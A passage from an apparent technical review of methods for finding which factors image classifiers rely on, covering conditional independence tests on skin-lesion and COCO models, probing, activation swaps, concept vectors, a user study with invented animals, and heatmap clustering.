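The simplest version of the test is partial correlation, which subtracts the class average from each factor value and from each output, then correlates the remainders. If squares get an average output of 0.9 and one blue square gets 0.7, that square's output remainder is −0.2. A correlation between the output and colour remainders can't come from the difference between squares and circles.

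Reimers and colleagues tested the method on their network for telling boxes from crosses. The network has a single filter, which shows which of seven patterns the network learned. For each pattern, the factor was the strength of its best match anywhere in the image.

| Pattern | Variance in output explained (r²) | p-value given the label | Matches the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | yes |
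| 2 | 0.985 | 0.608 | no |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.980 | no |
| 4 | 0.979 | 0.949 | no |
| 5 | 0.979 | 0.384 | no |
| 6 | 0.978 | 0.422 | no |
| 7 | 0.978 | 0.793 | no |

All seven patterns correlate almost perfectly with the output, but only the filter's pattern remains dependent on the output given the label. Every box contains all seven patterns, so match strengths differ between boxes only because of noise, a random amount between 0 and 0.1 added to each pixel. The output varies with the noise on the pixels that the filter matches. Because the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, the other patterns' match strengths carry little or no information about it. The example therefore nearly satisfies the assumption about other features, which helps explain why the test works so well here.

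### Everyday objects and two kinds of sparrow

MS COCO is a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 classes of object. Reimers and colleagues tested two published networks, ML-GCN and SRN, on it to see whether the score for each class depended on the object's size and position. They used the randomized conditional correlation test (RCOT), which calculates several random wave-shaped functions of the factor (size or position) and of the output, removes the part that the label predicts, and checks whether the remainders correlate, so it can detect many non-linear relationships. At a significance level of 0.001, chance alone should produce far fewer than one positive result per factor across the 80 classes.

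| Factor | Classes where it mattered, ML-GCN | Classes where it mattered, SRN |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 73 | 69 |
| Vertical position | 51 | 54 |
| Top or bottom half | 25 | 32 |
| Direction from the centre | 24 | 31 |
| Horizontal position | 10 | 16 |
| Left or right half | 1 | 1 |

ML-GCN was trained on images flipped horizontally at random, so its output should depend little on whether an object is in the left or right half. But flipping doesn't change an object's distance from the centre, so the network could still recognise central objects more easily. That would explain why horizontal position mattered for ten classes, while left versus right mattered for only one.

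The result for vertical position is harder to interpret because, in a photograph taken at eye level, nearer objects tend to appear both lower and larger. A network that responded only to size might therefore also seem to use vertical position.

For ML-GCN, area was not significant for sheep, elephants, bears, giraffes, kites, toasters and hairdryers. Reimers and colleagues suggest that the network may recognise some of these from context or from parts such as an animal's eyes. But toasters and hairdryers each appear in fewer than 75 images, compared with an average of 1,267 per object, so the test may have had too little data for those two. Reimers and colleagues also recommend ML-GCN over SRN because position was significant for fewer classes. That count is a weak basis for the choice because it doesn't measure how strongly either network depends on position.

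Their next experiment tested a bird classifier on only white-crowned and white-throated sparrows. Ornithologists distinguish the two mainly by the white-throated species' yellow lores (the areas between eye and bill) and white throat markings. Across all 120 images of the two species in the CUB200 dataset, neither the area nor the average hue of these markings had a significant relationship with the classifier's output given the species (p-values from 0.330 to 0.446). Reimers and colleagues concluded that the markings were irrelevant to the network and found this unsurprising, since networks often use complex features that people don't.

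With 120 images, a high p-value does not show that the classifier ignores a factor, since the classifier could still be making moderate use of it. At this sample size, a partial correlation test at the 5% level detects a true correlation of 0.1 only about one time in five, and a more general test such as RCOT is unlikely to do better on a linear relationship.

The choice of factors can also make the test miss a feature the network uses. An ornithologist checks whether a bird has a white throat, but the test measured how much of the image the white marking covers. Suppose a network outputs "white-throated" whenever it detects any white throat marking. Among white-throated sparrows, its output is the same whether the marking covers 1% or 3% of the image. The test would therefore find no dependence on the marking's size, even though painting over the marking would change the output for every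 one of these birds.

### Skin lesions and the dermatologists' rule

Dermatologists use the ABCD rule to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles by scoring a lesion's asymmetry, border, colours and dermoscopic structures (patterns visible under a special magnifier). In 2020, Reimers and colleagues tested whether a prize-winning classifier used symmetry. They found no significant dependence on symmetry in its melanoma output (p = 0.632), but a significant dependence in its output for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth (p = 0.022).

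A year later, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) examined 23 outputs in a larger study, *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features and bias*. Nine came from melanoma models and six from keratosis models, all built to the same design as the 2020 classifier. The other eight came from an ensemble of five networks that distinguishes eight diagnoses. Most of the tests used HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 lesion images. For each factor, the researchers ran three tests at a significance level of 0.01 and counted the factor as used if at least two were positive.

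| Test | What it checks after accounting for the label | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation | whether the factor and the output have a linear relationship | misses non-linear relationships |
| FCIT (fast conditional independence test) | whether a decision tree can predict one variable from the other | isn't a strict test of independence and has known failures |
| HSIC (Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion) | whether images with similar factor values tend to have similar outputs | depends on how it measures similarity; too slow for more than a sample of 1,000 images |

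Before testing the medical factors, they ran a control experiment with four factors that should carry little or no useful information. One was the lesion's orientation in the image. Another was its symmetry about a randomly chosen axis. The third was the image's number in the public archive, and the last was the digit that a handwriting classifier saw in the lesion's outline. Counting the individual results in the study gives these totals:

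| Control factor | Partial correlation | FCIT | HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 0 of 23 | 0 of 23 | 0 of 23 |
| Random symmetry | 0 of 23 | 1 of 23 | 5 of 23 |
| Image number | 1 of 23 | 3 of 23 | 5 of 23 |
| Digit class | 0 of 23 | 0 of 23 | 2 of 23 |
| All controls | 1 of 92 | 4 of 92 | 12 of 92 |

At a significance level of 0.01, chance should produce about one positive result in 92 tests. Partial correlation produces about that many, while HSIC produces 12 times as many. The vote leaves three positive results, two for the image number and one for random symmetry, but the paper's count includes only the first two.

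Some of these positives may be correct, because the image number could be informative. The archive gives consecutive numbers to images from the same source, and sources differ in their equipment and their patients' diseases. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) found that the source of a HAM10000 image is visible in the image and associated with malignancy, and ranked it as the most worrying potential shortcut in the collection. Both votes for the image number came from the ensemble, which was trained on HAM10000 and two other collections and so could have learned differences between sources.

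Random symmetry isn't a clean control either, since a round lesion is symmetrical about any axis. Four of the five HSIC positives for random symmetry came from melanoma models, and the study found that all nine melanoma models use asymmetry. Without the image number, the totals are 0, 1 and 7 out of 69. The errors aren't independent, because the study tested similar models on the same images.

The form of HSIC used here also has a flaw, because subtracting class averages removes differences between classes in average but not in spread. Suppose both the factor and the output vary three times as much among melanomas as among moles, but are unrelated within each group. An image whose factor value lies far from its class average is then probably a melanoma, so its output probably lies far from the class average too. HSIC can detect this relationship and wrongly indicate that the network uses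 the factor. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, give a continuous version of the same problem. Comparing the HSIC value with values from data shuffled within each class avoids the problem, but the 2021 study shuffled all images together.

The vote gives these results for the medical factors and for known sources of bias:

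| Factor | Melanoma models (9) | Keratosis models (6) | Ensemble outputs (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Border | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Colour | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Dermoscopic structures | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Patient's age | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Patient's sex | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Skin colour | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Coloured patches | 9 | 5 | 8 |

(For dermoscopic structures, the study's text reports one melanoma model and four keratosis models, which doesn't match its own list of test results.)

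The strongest positive finding was for asymmetry and border, where all three tests agreed on every melanoma model. For dermoscopic structures, HSIC was positive for 20 of the 23 outputs, but partial correlation was positive for only 4. Reimers and colleagues take this to mean that a lesion with many structures is harder to classify but doesn't look more like any particular disease. Differences in spread between diagnoses could produce the same pattern.

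The asymmetry results reverse those from 2020, when symmetry appeared to matter for keratosis but not for melanoma. The keratosis disagreement is minor, because the 2020 p-value of 0.022 would not have met the stricter threshold of 0.01. For melanoma, the earlier study used the validation set of a 2017 competition, which is much smaller than HAM10000, so it may have missed a real dependence. The two studies also measured symmetry with different software, used different tests and trained separate networks. The larger sample and the agreement between nine models make the later result more credible, but only for those models.

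The evidence about bias varies in quality. The measure of skin colour came from a ten-by-ten-pixel square in the top left corner of the image, so it also reflects lighting and camera settings. A network can't see a patient's age directly and would have to infer it from signs such as body hair. Whether using age is a fault depends on the designers. Reimers and colleagues list age as a bias, whereas Pavlak and colleagues left age and sex out of their ranking of potential shortcuts because both are clinically relevant.

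### Testing throughout training

In *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence*, Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2022) repeated such tests during training to see when networks begin to use each factor. They replaced partial correlation and FCIT, which they don't consider strict tests of conditional independence, with three other tests: RCOT; a version of HSIC with shuffling within each class; and CMIknn, which uses neighbouring data points to estimate how much information two variables share given a third.

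The first test used an artificial task in which each example has 100 random numbers and only the signs of the first and last determine the class. Before training, the vote counted 26 of the 100 inputs as used. After 13 rounds of training, the network had learned a nearly straight boundary between the classes and used three inputs. From round 45, it used only the two relevant ones. The method thus gave the right answer for a trained network on a task where the correct factors were known and the inputs were unrelated to one another.

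The tests disagreed about a network that learned to tell handwritten threes from eights. The factors were the image's similarity to 20 average images, ten of digits and ten of items of clothing. CMIknn indicated that the network used nearly all 20 throughout training, while the other tests indicated fewer. Penzel and colleagues treat this as a failure of CMIknn. However, all the similarities are computed from the same pixels, so many of them probably correlate with the features that the network does use. CMIknn might therefore have detected real dependence that the other tests missed, and a majority vote among the tests can't rule this out.

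In their last experiment, they trained two copies of one architecture to recognise melanoma in more than 33,000 images, one starting from random weights and the other from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Both used about 60% of the 12 factors from the 2021 study, including lesion colour and the image number. The pretrained network relied more on the border, while the other relied more on dermoscopic structures. A second run from random weights gave very similar results to the first, so the difference probably comes from pretraining. The experiment is a real-data example of networks learning the same task from different factors.

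### Factors that only appear to be used

The most serious objection to the method is that correlated factors can produce false positives. Suppose the network's output equals some factor X′ and doesn't depend on X, but X and X′ have a correlation of r among images with the same label. The partial correlation between X and the output is then also r, so the test result indicates that the network uses X, although changing X alone would not change the output.

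More data makes this problem worse. With n images, the smallest correlation that is significant at the 1% level is about 2.58/√n, which is 0.08 for 1,000 images and 0.026 for 10,000. If asymmetry and border irregularity had a correlation of only 0.05 among melanomas and among moles, a test on 10,000 images would almost always indicate that a network using one also uses the other. A label that covers several diagnoses can cause the same error, because the diagnosis then acts as an X′.

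If X′ has been measured, the test can hold it fixed as well. Let q be the within-class correlation between X′ and the output, and let s be the one between X and the output. The partial correlation given both the label and X′ is

(s − rq) / √((1 − r²)(1 − q²)).

If the output is a linear function of X′ plus unrelated noise, then s = rq and the result is zero. For example, if r = 0.5 and q = 0.8, X has a correlation of 0.4 with the output, which disappears when X′ is held fixed. This assumes that X′ has been measured accurately, since measurement error would leave some of the correlation in place.

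Researchers can also choose factors that overlap less. The length of a lesion's border partly reflects the lesion's area, so Reimers and colleagues measured the border as 4πA/L², where A is the area and L is the border's length. This equals 1 for a circle of any size and falls as the border becomes more irregular.

Penzel and colleagues instead make the weaker claim that the method can show that the network uses information contained in a feature, but not that changing the feature would change the prediction. This is enough to warn an engineer of a problem, but not to show what to fix. If a melanoma model's output varies with age among patients with the same diagnosis, its errors probably differ between age groups, whatever the network responds to in the image.

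Without further assumptions, no better test on the same three variables would solve the problem. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) describes two different causal scenarios that give exactly the same joint distribution of label, attribute and score. The other input features don't help to distinguish the scenarios unless one knows what those features mean or how they are causally related. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) similarly proves that, in general, no criterion based on observed data can decide whether a protected attribute, such as sex, influences an optimal prediction only through variables that people have accepted as legitimate.

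These results concern observational data, but researchers can also give a network new inputs. The statistical tests alone couldn't show whether networks responded to the coloured patches or to something else about the images containing them. The experiments with pasted patches showed that the patches themselves can change the output.

### Uses that the test can't detect

The opposite error occurs if the output doesn't vary within a class. Suppose a network outputs exactly 1 for every square and 0 for every circle. No factor can correlate with its output once the label is given, because the output is then constant. This would be true whether the network used shape or, in data where every square is red, colour. In two of the control tests from 2021, the labels already explained all the variation in the output, so those tests could not have been positive.

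An accurate network can therefore appear to use none of the factors. Testing its numerical score instead of its final answer helps if the score still varies. The box and cross example worked because the score varied with the noise in each image. Testing on difficult images also helps, because the network's outputs vary more on them.

Numerical scores don't help when the intended factor is identical to the label. For example, when the label is shape, shape doesn't vary among squares, so it can't be correlated with the output. The method is better suited to finding unintended factors than to confirming that a network uses the intended one. It can also miss effects that change individual outputs but cancel out across the dataset.

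### The limits of any conditional independence test

A more general difficulty arises when the factor held fixed is continuous, as lesion area is. Almost no two lesions have exactly the same area, so the test has to compare lesions of similar area and assume that small differences don't matter. Shah and Peters prove that no test can avoid assumptions of this kind. If a test has a false positive rate of at most 5% for every continuous distribution in which two variables are independent given a third, it detects any real dependence with a probability of at most 5%, which is no better than ignoring the data and reporting a dependence at random one time in 20.

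*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to illustrate why conditional independence is hard to test. Let C be a random number and D its thirtieth decimal digit. Let A and B each be D plus independent noise of variance 1. A and B have a correlation of about 0.89, and C seems unrelated to either. Yet C determines D, so A and B are independent given C. No realistic test would use the thirtieth decimal digit of C. Shah and Peters show that every real dependence has a counterpart like this, in which the variables are conditionally independent but the test cannot detect the difference.

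The theorem doesn't apply when the label is the only variable held fixed. A label has only a few values, so one can test for ordinary independence within each class and combine the results. Shuffling within classes controls the false positive rate. The theorem does apply when researchers try to account for a correlated factor by holding a continuous X′ fixed.

In practice, researchers have to restrict the kinds of relationship they consider. Shah and Peters propose the generalised covariance measure for this purpose. It predicts both X and the output from the variables held fixed, then tests whether the two sets of prediction errors have zero covariance. In large samples, false positives stay under control if the product of the two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size, and some milder conditions hold. Many standard regression methods can achieve this when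 the relationships are smooth. However, the measure can miss a dependence that is non-linear or that cancels out on average.

More flexible tests have the opposite weakness. *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (2024) describes how they detect more kinds of dependence than simple tests but produce more false positives in finite samples. He et al. trace those false positives mainly to inaccurate regressions. If both regressions miss part of the influence of X′, the missed parts remain in both sets of errors and correlate with each other. They also found that tuning the test to detect more real dependence can increase false positives.

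Holding many factors fixed can also make real dependences harder to detect. *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery* (2012), which introduced the test that RCOT approximates, reports simulations with sample sizes of 200 and 400. The test missed more real dependences as the number of conditioning variables grew, but considerably fewer with 400 samples than with 200.

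### Screening attributes before training

All these tests require someone to name the factor in advance. Medical datasets often record dozens of attributes, such as the clinic, the camera or the presence of a ruler in the picture. Pavlak and colleagues offer a way to decide which of them to examine first, before anyone trains a diagnostic network. They calculate two quantities for each attribute A:

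- Utility is the mutual information between A and the label Y, which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about the label.
- Detectability is the information that a network's prediction of A, made from the image alone, shares with the true value of A once Y is known.

An attribute that scores high on both and has no medical relevance is a likely shortcut.

The researchers used an "invisible artifact" to show why detectability has to take the label into account. They left the images unchanged and assigned each one a random tag that was more common among malignant lesions. Networks trained to predict the tag did much better than chance because they picked up signs of malignancy and inferred the tag from those. Once the label was held fixed, the predictions contained no detectable information about the tag.

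To test whether high scores predict harm, Pavlak and colleagues added visible and nearly invisible artifacts to HAM10000 images, varying how strongly the artifacts were associated with malignancy. They trained diagnostic networks on these images and tested them on images where the association was reversed. The screening detected 32 of 36 combinations of artifact and bias. The four it missed all involved very mild image compression, which had almost no effect on the diagnostic networks. Among artifacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to cause larger drops in performance, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.80.

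On the unaltered HAM10000 images, data source ranked first, followed by skin tone, the presence of a ruler, and ink markings on the skin. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) extends the approach to data other than images. Both versions rank risks in the dataset, but a network trained on it may ignore a highly ranked attribute. Neither can rank an attribute that nobody recorded.

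## Reading the network's interior and its explanations

A researcher with access to a network's weights can look for a factor in its inner layers as well as in its outputs. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict the factor from the network's activations while the network stays unchanged. The researcher runs the network on images with known factors, records the activations of one layer, trains the probe on some of these records and tests it on the rest. If the probe does clearly better than chance, the layer probably encodes the factor.

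### Encoded but unused

Suppose a layer has two units. One is +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and the other is +1 for red objects and −1 for blue ones. The network's output depends only on the first unit. A probe for colour scores 100%, yet recolouring an object never changes the output. The probe would score the same if the output depended on colour alone, so its success doesn't show whether the network uses colour.

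Networks often encode factors that their task doesn't require. Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour and shape even from untrained networks with random weights.

If the factors are correlated, a probe can succeed even when the layer doesn't encode the factor being probed. For example, suppose colour matches shape in 95% of the original images. If the colour unit is removed from the layer, a colour probe trained on those images can still score 95% by outputting "red" for squares and "blue" for circles. On images with random colours, its accuracy falls to 50%. A probe should therefore be tested on images in which the factors vary independently, or at least by comparing images with the same label.

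A linear probe can miss a factor that the layer stores in a complicated form, while a very flexible probe may extract the factor largely through its own computation. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) warns that, under certain conditions, probes trained to predict meaningless noise can score above chance.

### Removing and swapping activations

To test for use, one can delete the factor from the activations and see what happens to the output. *Amnesic Probing* does this with language models. If a model uses a property such as a word's part of speech, removing it should make the model worse at predicting words. In the simplest case, a probe reads the factor along one direction v of length 1, and the deletion is

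a′ = a − (a · v)v,

where a is the list of activations. In the two-unit layer, deleting colour sets the second unit to zero. A network that uses only shape gives the same outputs as before, while one that uses only colour can no longer tell the classes apart.

In the experiments, a high probing score did not mean that the model used the property to predict words. How the model used a property also depended on whether the word to be predicted was hidden, as it mostly is during training, or visible.

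Deleting a direction may change the output even if the network doesn't use the factor, because deleting any direction may damage the network. Deleting a random direction provides a comparison. If the output doesn't change, the network may still use the factor, since the layer may also store it in a form that the probe can't detect. The bias effect in the simulated brain scans may have survived in this way after a remedy appeared to remove it.

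Swapping activations between images avoids some of the damage, because each activation comes from a real image. *CAuSE* (2025) describes this procedure, called an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on one image and stores the activation of a chosen unit. The researcher then runs the network on a second image, with that unit held at the stored value, and records the output.

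In this example, the second image is a red square, which both networks call "square". The stored activation comes from a blue circle.

| Unit taken from the blue circle | Output of the shape-reading network | Output of the colour-reading network |
|---|---|---|
| Shape unit | circle | square |
| Colour unit | square | circle |

The two networks have identical activations in this layer, so no probe could tell them apart, but one swap is enough.

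In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger and colleagues made swapping part of a more general method, causal abstraction analysis. The survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) explains that the researcher first proposes a causal model of how the network might solve the task, then uses swaps to check whether the network behaves like that model. The two can be compared because a neural network is also a causal model, with an equation for every unit.

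For the squares and circles, the proposed model could be "find the shape, then output it". The researcher matches the model's shape variable to a unit in the network and makes the same swap in both. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains how interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model and the network give the same output, measures how closely the network approximates the model. If a factor is spread over many units, the swap applies to combinations of them.

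The accuracy should be compared with a baseline. If the two images in a pair have independent shapes, the shapes are the same half of the time, so a correct classifier whose output doesn't depend on the swapped unit would agree with the proposed model on 50% of swaps. Only pairs with different shapes are informative for this hypothesis.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) turns the test into a training method that penalises the network when its output after a swap differs from the causal model's. Designers who know the generative factors could use this method to encourage the structure they want.

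### The same features put to a different use

Retraining only the last layer of a network also separates what the network encodes from what it uses, because the activations feeding that layer stay the same. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried this on a medical dataset of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles. The task is to classify each follicle as primordial or growing. The valid criterion is the number of cell layers around the follicle, but a network could use size as a shortcut, since 83% of the primordial follicles are small and 80% of the growing ones are large.

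A ResNet-18 was trained in the ordinary way. Its last layer was then retrained on 93 images from each of the four combinations of stage and size, so that size no longer predicted the stage.

| Network | Average accuracy over the four groups | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.5% | 48.1% |
| Last layer retrained | 82.7% | 70.8% |

A probe for size in the earlier layers would give exactly the same result before and after the retraining, so the improvement must come from how the last layer combines the features. The test set has only about 150 images, so the worst-group figures in particular are rough. These figures also measure the effect of size only indirectly, through the errors.

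On a synthetic dataset of bright and dark squares, where a misleading background had kept the average at 51.1%, the same procedure raised it only to 52.1%. The retraining set had 32 images, all taken from the original training data, and the network already classified them perfectly, which left almost no error to correct. The small gain therefore does not show that the features lacked the brightness of the square.

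### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

A probe tests one factor at a time. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) proposes three scores that describe how a whole set of factors is arranged in a code, the list of numbers a model computes for an input. The paper tests the scores on models that compress or generate images, but a layer of a classifier also produces a code.

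The method trains one regression model per factor to predict that factor from the code. Let R_ij be the importance of unit i for predicting factor j. For a linear model, this is the size of the unit's weight.

Disentanglement measures whether a unit serves only one factor. Divide the unit's importances by their sum to get shares P_ij, and calculate

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij,

where K is the number of factors. D_i is 1 if the unit matters for a single factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. A unit whose importance is 90% for shape and 10% for colour scores 0.53. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to units with more total importance, so that inactive units hardly count.

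Completeness applies the same formula to each factor instead of each unit, using the number of units as the base of the logarithm. It is 1 if a single unit captures the factor and 0 if all units contribute equally. Informativeness is the error in predicting the factor, so a lower value is better.

In a classifier, disentanglement and completeness scores describe how easily a person could find the factors in a layer, but they don't measure how much the classifier relies on those factors. A layer with one unit for shape and one for colour scores 1 on both, whichever unit the output depends on. Replacing the two units with their sum and difference makes each new unit matter equally for both factors, so both scores drop to 0, but a linear output layer can undo the change exactly and give the same answers as before.

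A good classifier may also score poorly on informativeness for some factors. If colour is irrelevant to the task, for example, a network can discard it and still classify accurately.

The results also depend on the regression model. Eastwood and Williams rendered teapots with five known factors: two viewing angles and the amounts of red, green and blue. Linear regression predicted the factors more accurately from the code of InfoGAN, an image generator (error 0.23), than from that of a variational autoencoder (0.37). Random forests, which can capture non-linear relationships, did better with the autoencoder's code (0.09) than with InfoGAN's (0.13). The autoencoder's code contained information about the factors that a linear model couldn't fully extract.

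Some factors can't fit neatly into one unit. A full rotation returns the teapot to its starting position, so a model may store the angle in two units that behave like its sine and cosine. The completeness score penalises this, even though the two units together fully encode the angle.

### Concept activation vectors

Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018 to connect a direction in the activations with the output. Unlike sparse dictionaries, which search for directions without labels, the method needs examples with and without a chosen concept, such as red objects and blue ones. A linear classifier learns to separate their activations, and its weights form the vector v. The sensitivity of a class to the concept is then

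S = ∇f(a) · v,

the rate at which the class output f changes as the activations a move along v. Because it involves the output, S goes further than a probe. But it can still be wrong if v points in the wrong direction, and correlated factors make that likely.

The two-unit layer shows how large the error can be. Delzer and Bender mostly recommend a version of the method, proposed by Pahde and colleagues, that sets v to the covariance between each activation and the concept label, divided by the variance of the label. In the original images, colour and shape have a correlation of 0.9, so the vector for colour is (0.9, 1), which points almost as much towards shape as towards colour. Scaled to length 1, it gives these sensitivities, with the output equal to the unit that each network uses:

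| Images used to find the colour direction | Shape-reading network | Colour-reading network |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Squares only | 0 | 1 |

A vector computed from all images makes the network that ignores colour look nearly as sensitive to it as the network that uses only colour. If the vector is computed from squares alone, shape doesn't vary, and the vector becomes (0, 1). Delzer and Bender therefore compute their vectors from images of a single class. This works only if the class contains both colours, and it doesn't separate colour from any other factor that varies with it among the squares.

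Noise can also distort the original version, which uses a classifier's weights. If one unit equals the concept plus some noise and a second equals the noise alone, the second is a suppressor variable, like the wall's brightness. The classifier gives it weight, so the vector points partly towards a unit unrelated to the concept. The covariance version avoids this because the second unit's covariance with the concept is zero.

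*On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) raises two other objections. Sensitivity describes the effect of a small step along one direction, so it can miss concepts that matter only in combination. Also, a list of ten high-scoring concepts may explain little of what the network does.

They propose to measure how much of the network's accuracy survives when only the concept scores are available. The researcher trains a small model to reconstruct the layer's activations from the concept scores, passes these through the rest of the network, and calculates

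η = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the network − chance).

They also use the term completeness for η, but it is unrelated to the completeness of Eastwood and Williams. An extreme example is a network that outputs whether an odd number of m independent yes-or-no concepts are present. Knowing all but one of the concepts leaves accuracy at chance, so η is 0, and adding the last one raises η to 1.

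Correlation between factors can also make η misleading. In the original images, colour alone predicts the shape-reading network's output 95% of the time, which gives η = (0.95 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.9 for a concept that the network ignores. A high η means only that the concepts suffice to predict the output on these data. Testing whether the network uses them requires a deletion, a swap or a change to the image.

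### Two invented animals

Probes and concept vectors start from a named factor. Other explanation methods, such as heatmaps, are supposed to help people discover factors they hadn't thought of. With ordinary photographs, researchers have a hard time checking whether people reach the right conclusion, because nobody knows what the network relies on. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues built the Two4Two dataset to check this in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (2022).

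Its images show two abstract animals made of eight blocks, Peeky and Stretchy. One pair of legs is moved inwards on Peeky and outwards on Stretchy. The leg position runs from 0 to 1, and both animals are equally likely between 0.48 and 0.52. In and near that range, Stretchies tend to be red and Peekies blue, so colour gives the network extra information. Block shape, which varies from cubes to spheres, also correlates with the animal overall, but not where the leg position is ambiguous. Background colour and posture are unrelated to the class.

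Sixt and colleagues tested what the trained network used by rendering pairs of images that differed in a single factor and comparing the network's outputs. They recorded how often the answer flipped and how much the logit (the output before conversion to a probability) changed. They also fitted a straight line to predict the change in the logit from the change in the factor. The line's R² is the share of the variation in logit changes that it explains.

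| Factor changed | Answer flipped | Median change in logit | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |

These measurements, like the causal concept effect, come from interventions, but the choice of measure still matters. Bending the animal flips the network's answer almost as often as changing the shape of its blocks. R² is lower for bending, because bending moves the output up and down with no consistent direction. The study therefore counts bending and background as irrelevant. Strictly, the network does use both, since changing them sometimes changes its answer. A straight-line fit would also miss an effect that depends on a second factor.

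The researchers then asked people which factors were relevant to the network. All participants had an academic degree, watched three tutorial videos and passed a comprehension test. Each saw one of three kinds of explanation:

- The baseline was a plain grid of 50 images in five columns, sorted from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy.
- The counterfactuals showed an animal changing gradually as the network's output moved from one class to the other. The network was invertible, so the researchers could shift its internal features towards the other class and convert them back into an image.
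- The concepts were directions that an algorithm had found in the activations, each illustrated by example images with highlighted regions.

In a first study with 50 people, participants who saw the grid judged leg position correctly 86% of the time but colour only 49%, so there was room for better explanations. The main study had 240 participants, 80 for each kind of explanation, and 192 remained after exclusions for poor or confused written answers.

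| Explanation | All factors | Legs | Colour | Block shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image grid | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 93.0% | 95.8% | 70.4% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 100.0% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% |

Neither method beat the grid overall. Participants did better with the counterfactuals than with the grid, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). The counterfactuals did help people notice the legs and the colour. Participants who saw the concepts did worse than random guessing. More than 80% of them thought the background was relevant, and over half thought the legs were not. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted on its own, but the highlighted regions often covered the whole animal. Colour, shape and posture all occupy the same pixels, so highlighting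 a region could not distinguish them.

The study excluded 21 people from the concepts group and nine from the grid group. If those 21 would have done badly, the true result for concepts is even worse, so the comparison with the grid probably holds. The small difference between the grid and the counterfactuals is less certain, because 18 people dropped out of the counterfactual group.

Counterfactuals did worse than the grid on the background because some participants took a slight change in it as a sign that it was relevant. Sixt and colleagues trained a second network to measure the factors in the counterfactual images. On average, the leg position changed by 0.662 over a series and the background by only 0.045, but 21 participants noticed the background change and 12 of them concluded that it was relevant. The block shape changed by 0.624 and the colour by 0.440, even though colour alone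 had the larger effect on the output. People who ranked factors by how much they changed would have put these two in the wrong order.

### Sorting images by their heatmaps

A large dataset produces too many heatmaps for a person to inspect. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) automatically groups similar heatmaps, in the hope that each group corresponds to one strategy the network uses to classify images. If the heatmaps for some images of smiling people centre on the mouth and others centre on a watermark, the network is probably using the watermark as a shortcut.

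Delzer and Bender tested whether these groups match the recorded factors. For most datasets they drew 1,000 images in which a misleading factor matched the label up to 98% of the time, so that the rarest combinations had only ten images each. They then compared each group that SpRAy found with the true value of the factor:

| Dataset | Misleading factor | Correct images in the least accurate group |
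|---|---|---|
| Squares | background brightness | 81.8% |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | hospital's colour cast | 64.5% |
| Follicles | size | 63.4% |
| Smiling faces (CelebA) | opacity of a watermark | 20.0% |
| Blond hair (CelebA) | gender | no usable groups |

(The squares, tissue slides and smiling faces each had two versions, and the table gives one of them. SpRAy produced no usable groups, or only some of them, for the other version of the last two.)

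Only six of the 30 unsmiling faces that SpRAy assigned to the bold-watermark group had a bold watermark. The researchers had to draw even these groups by hand on two-dimensional plots, after trying many settings, because standard clustering algorithms almost never gave usable ones. They knew which factor they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't would have found the same groups. Clear-looking heatmaps did not guarantee good groups, and on the squares, heatmaps of lower visual quality often produced very good ones.

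Some of the explanations that appeared to fail may have been correct. In the tissue slides, SpRAy picked out a black bar across a few images instead of the colour cast. The bar happened to appear in only one class, so the network may well have used it. For blond hair, the images often grouped by background colour, which may also have been correlated with the label in the sample. The dataset doesn't record either feature, so we can't tell from its known factors whether the heatmaps were wrong or revealed something new.

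### Plausible heatmaps and changed behaviour

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* tests whether training a network until its heatmaps highlight the right region changes what the network relies on. Its cFMNIST images place items of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset on photographs from CIFAR-10, and the network has to name the item. The shortcut is a coloured square in the corner, the type of background or a tint over the whole image. It matches the item in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images.

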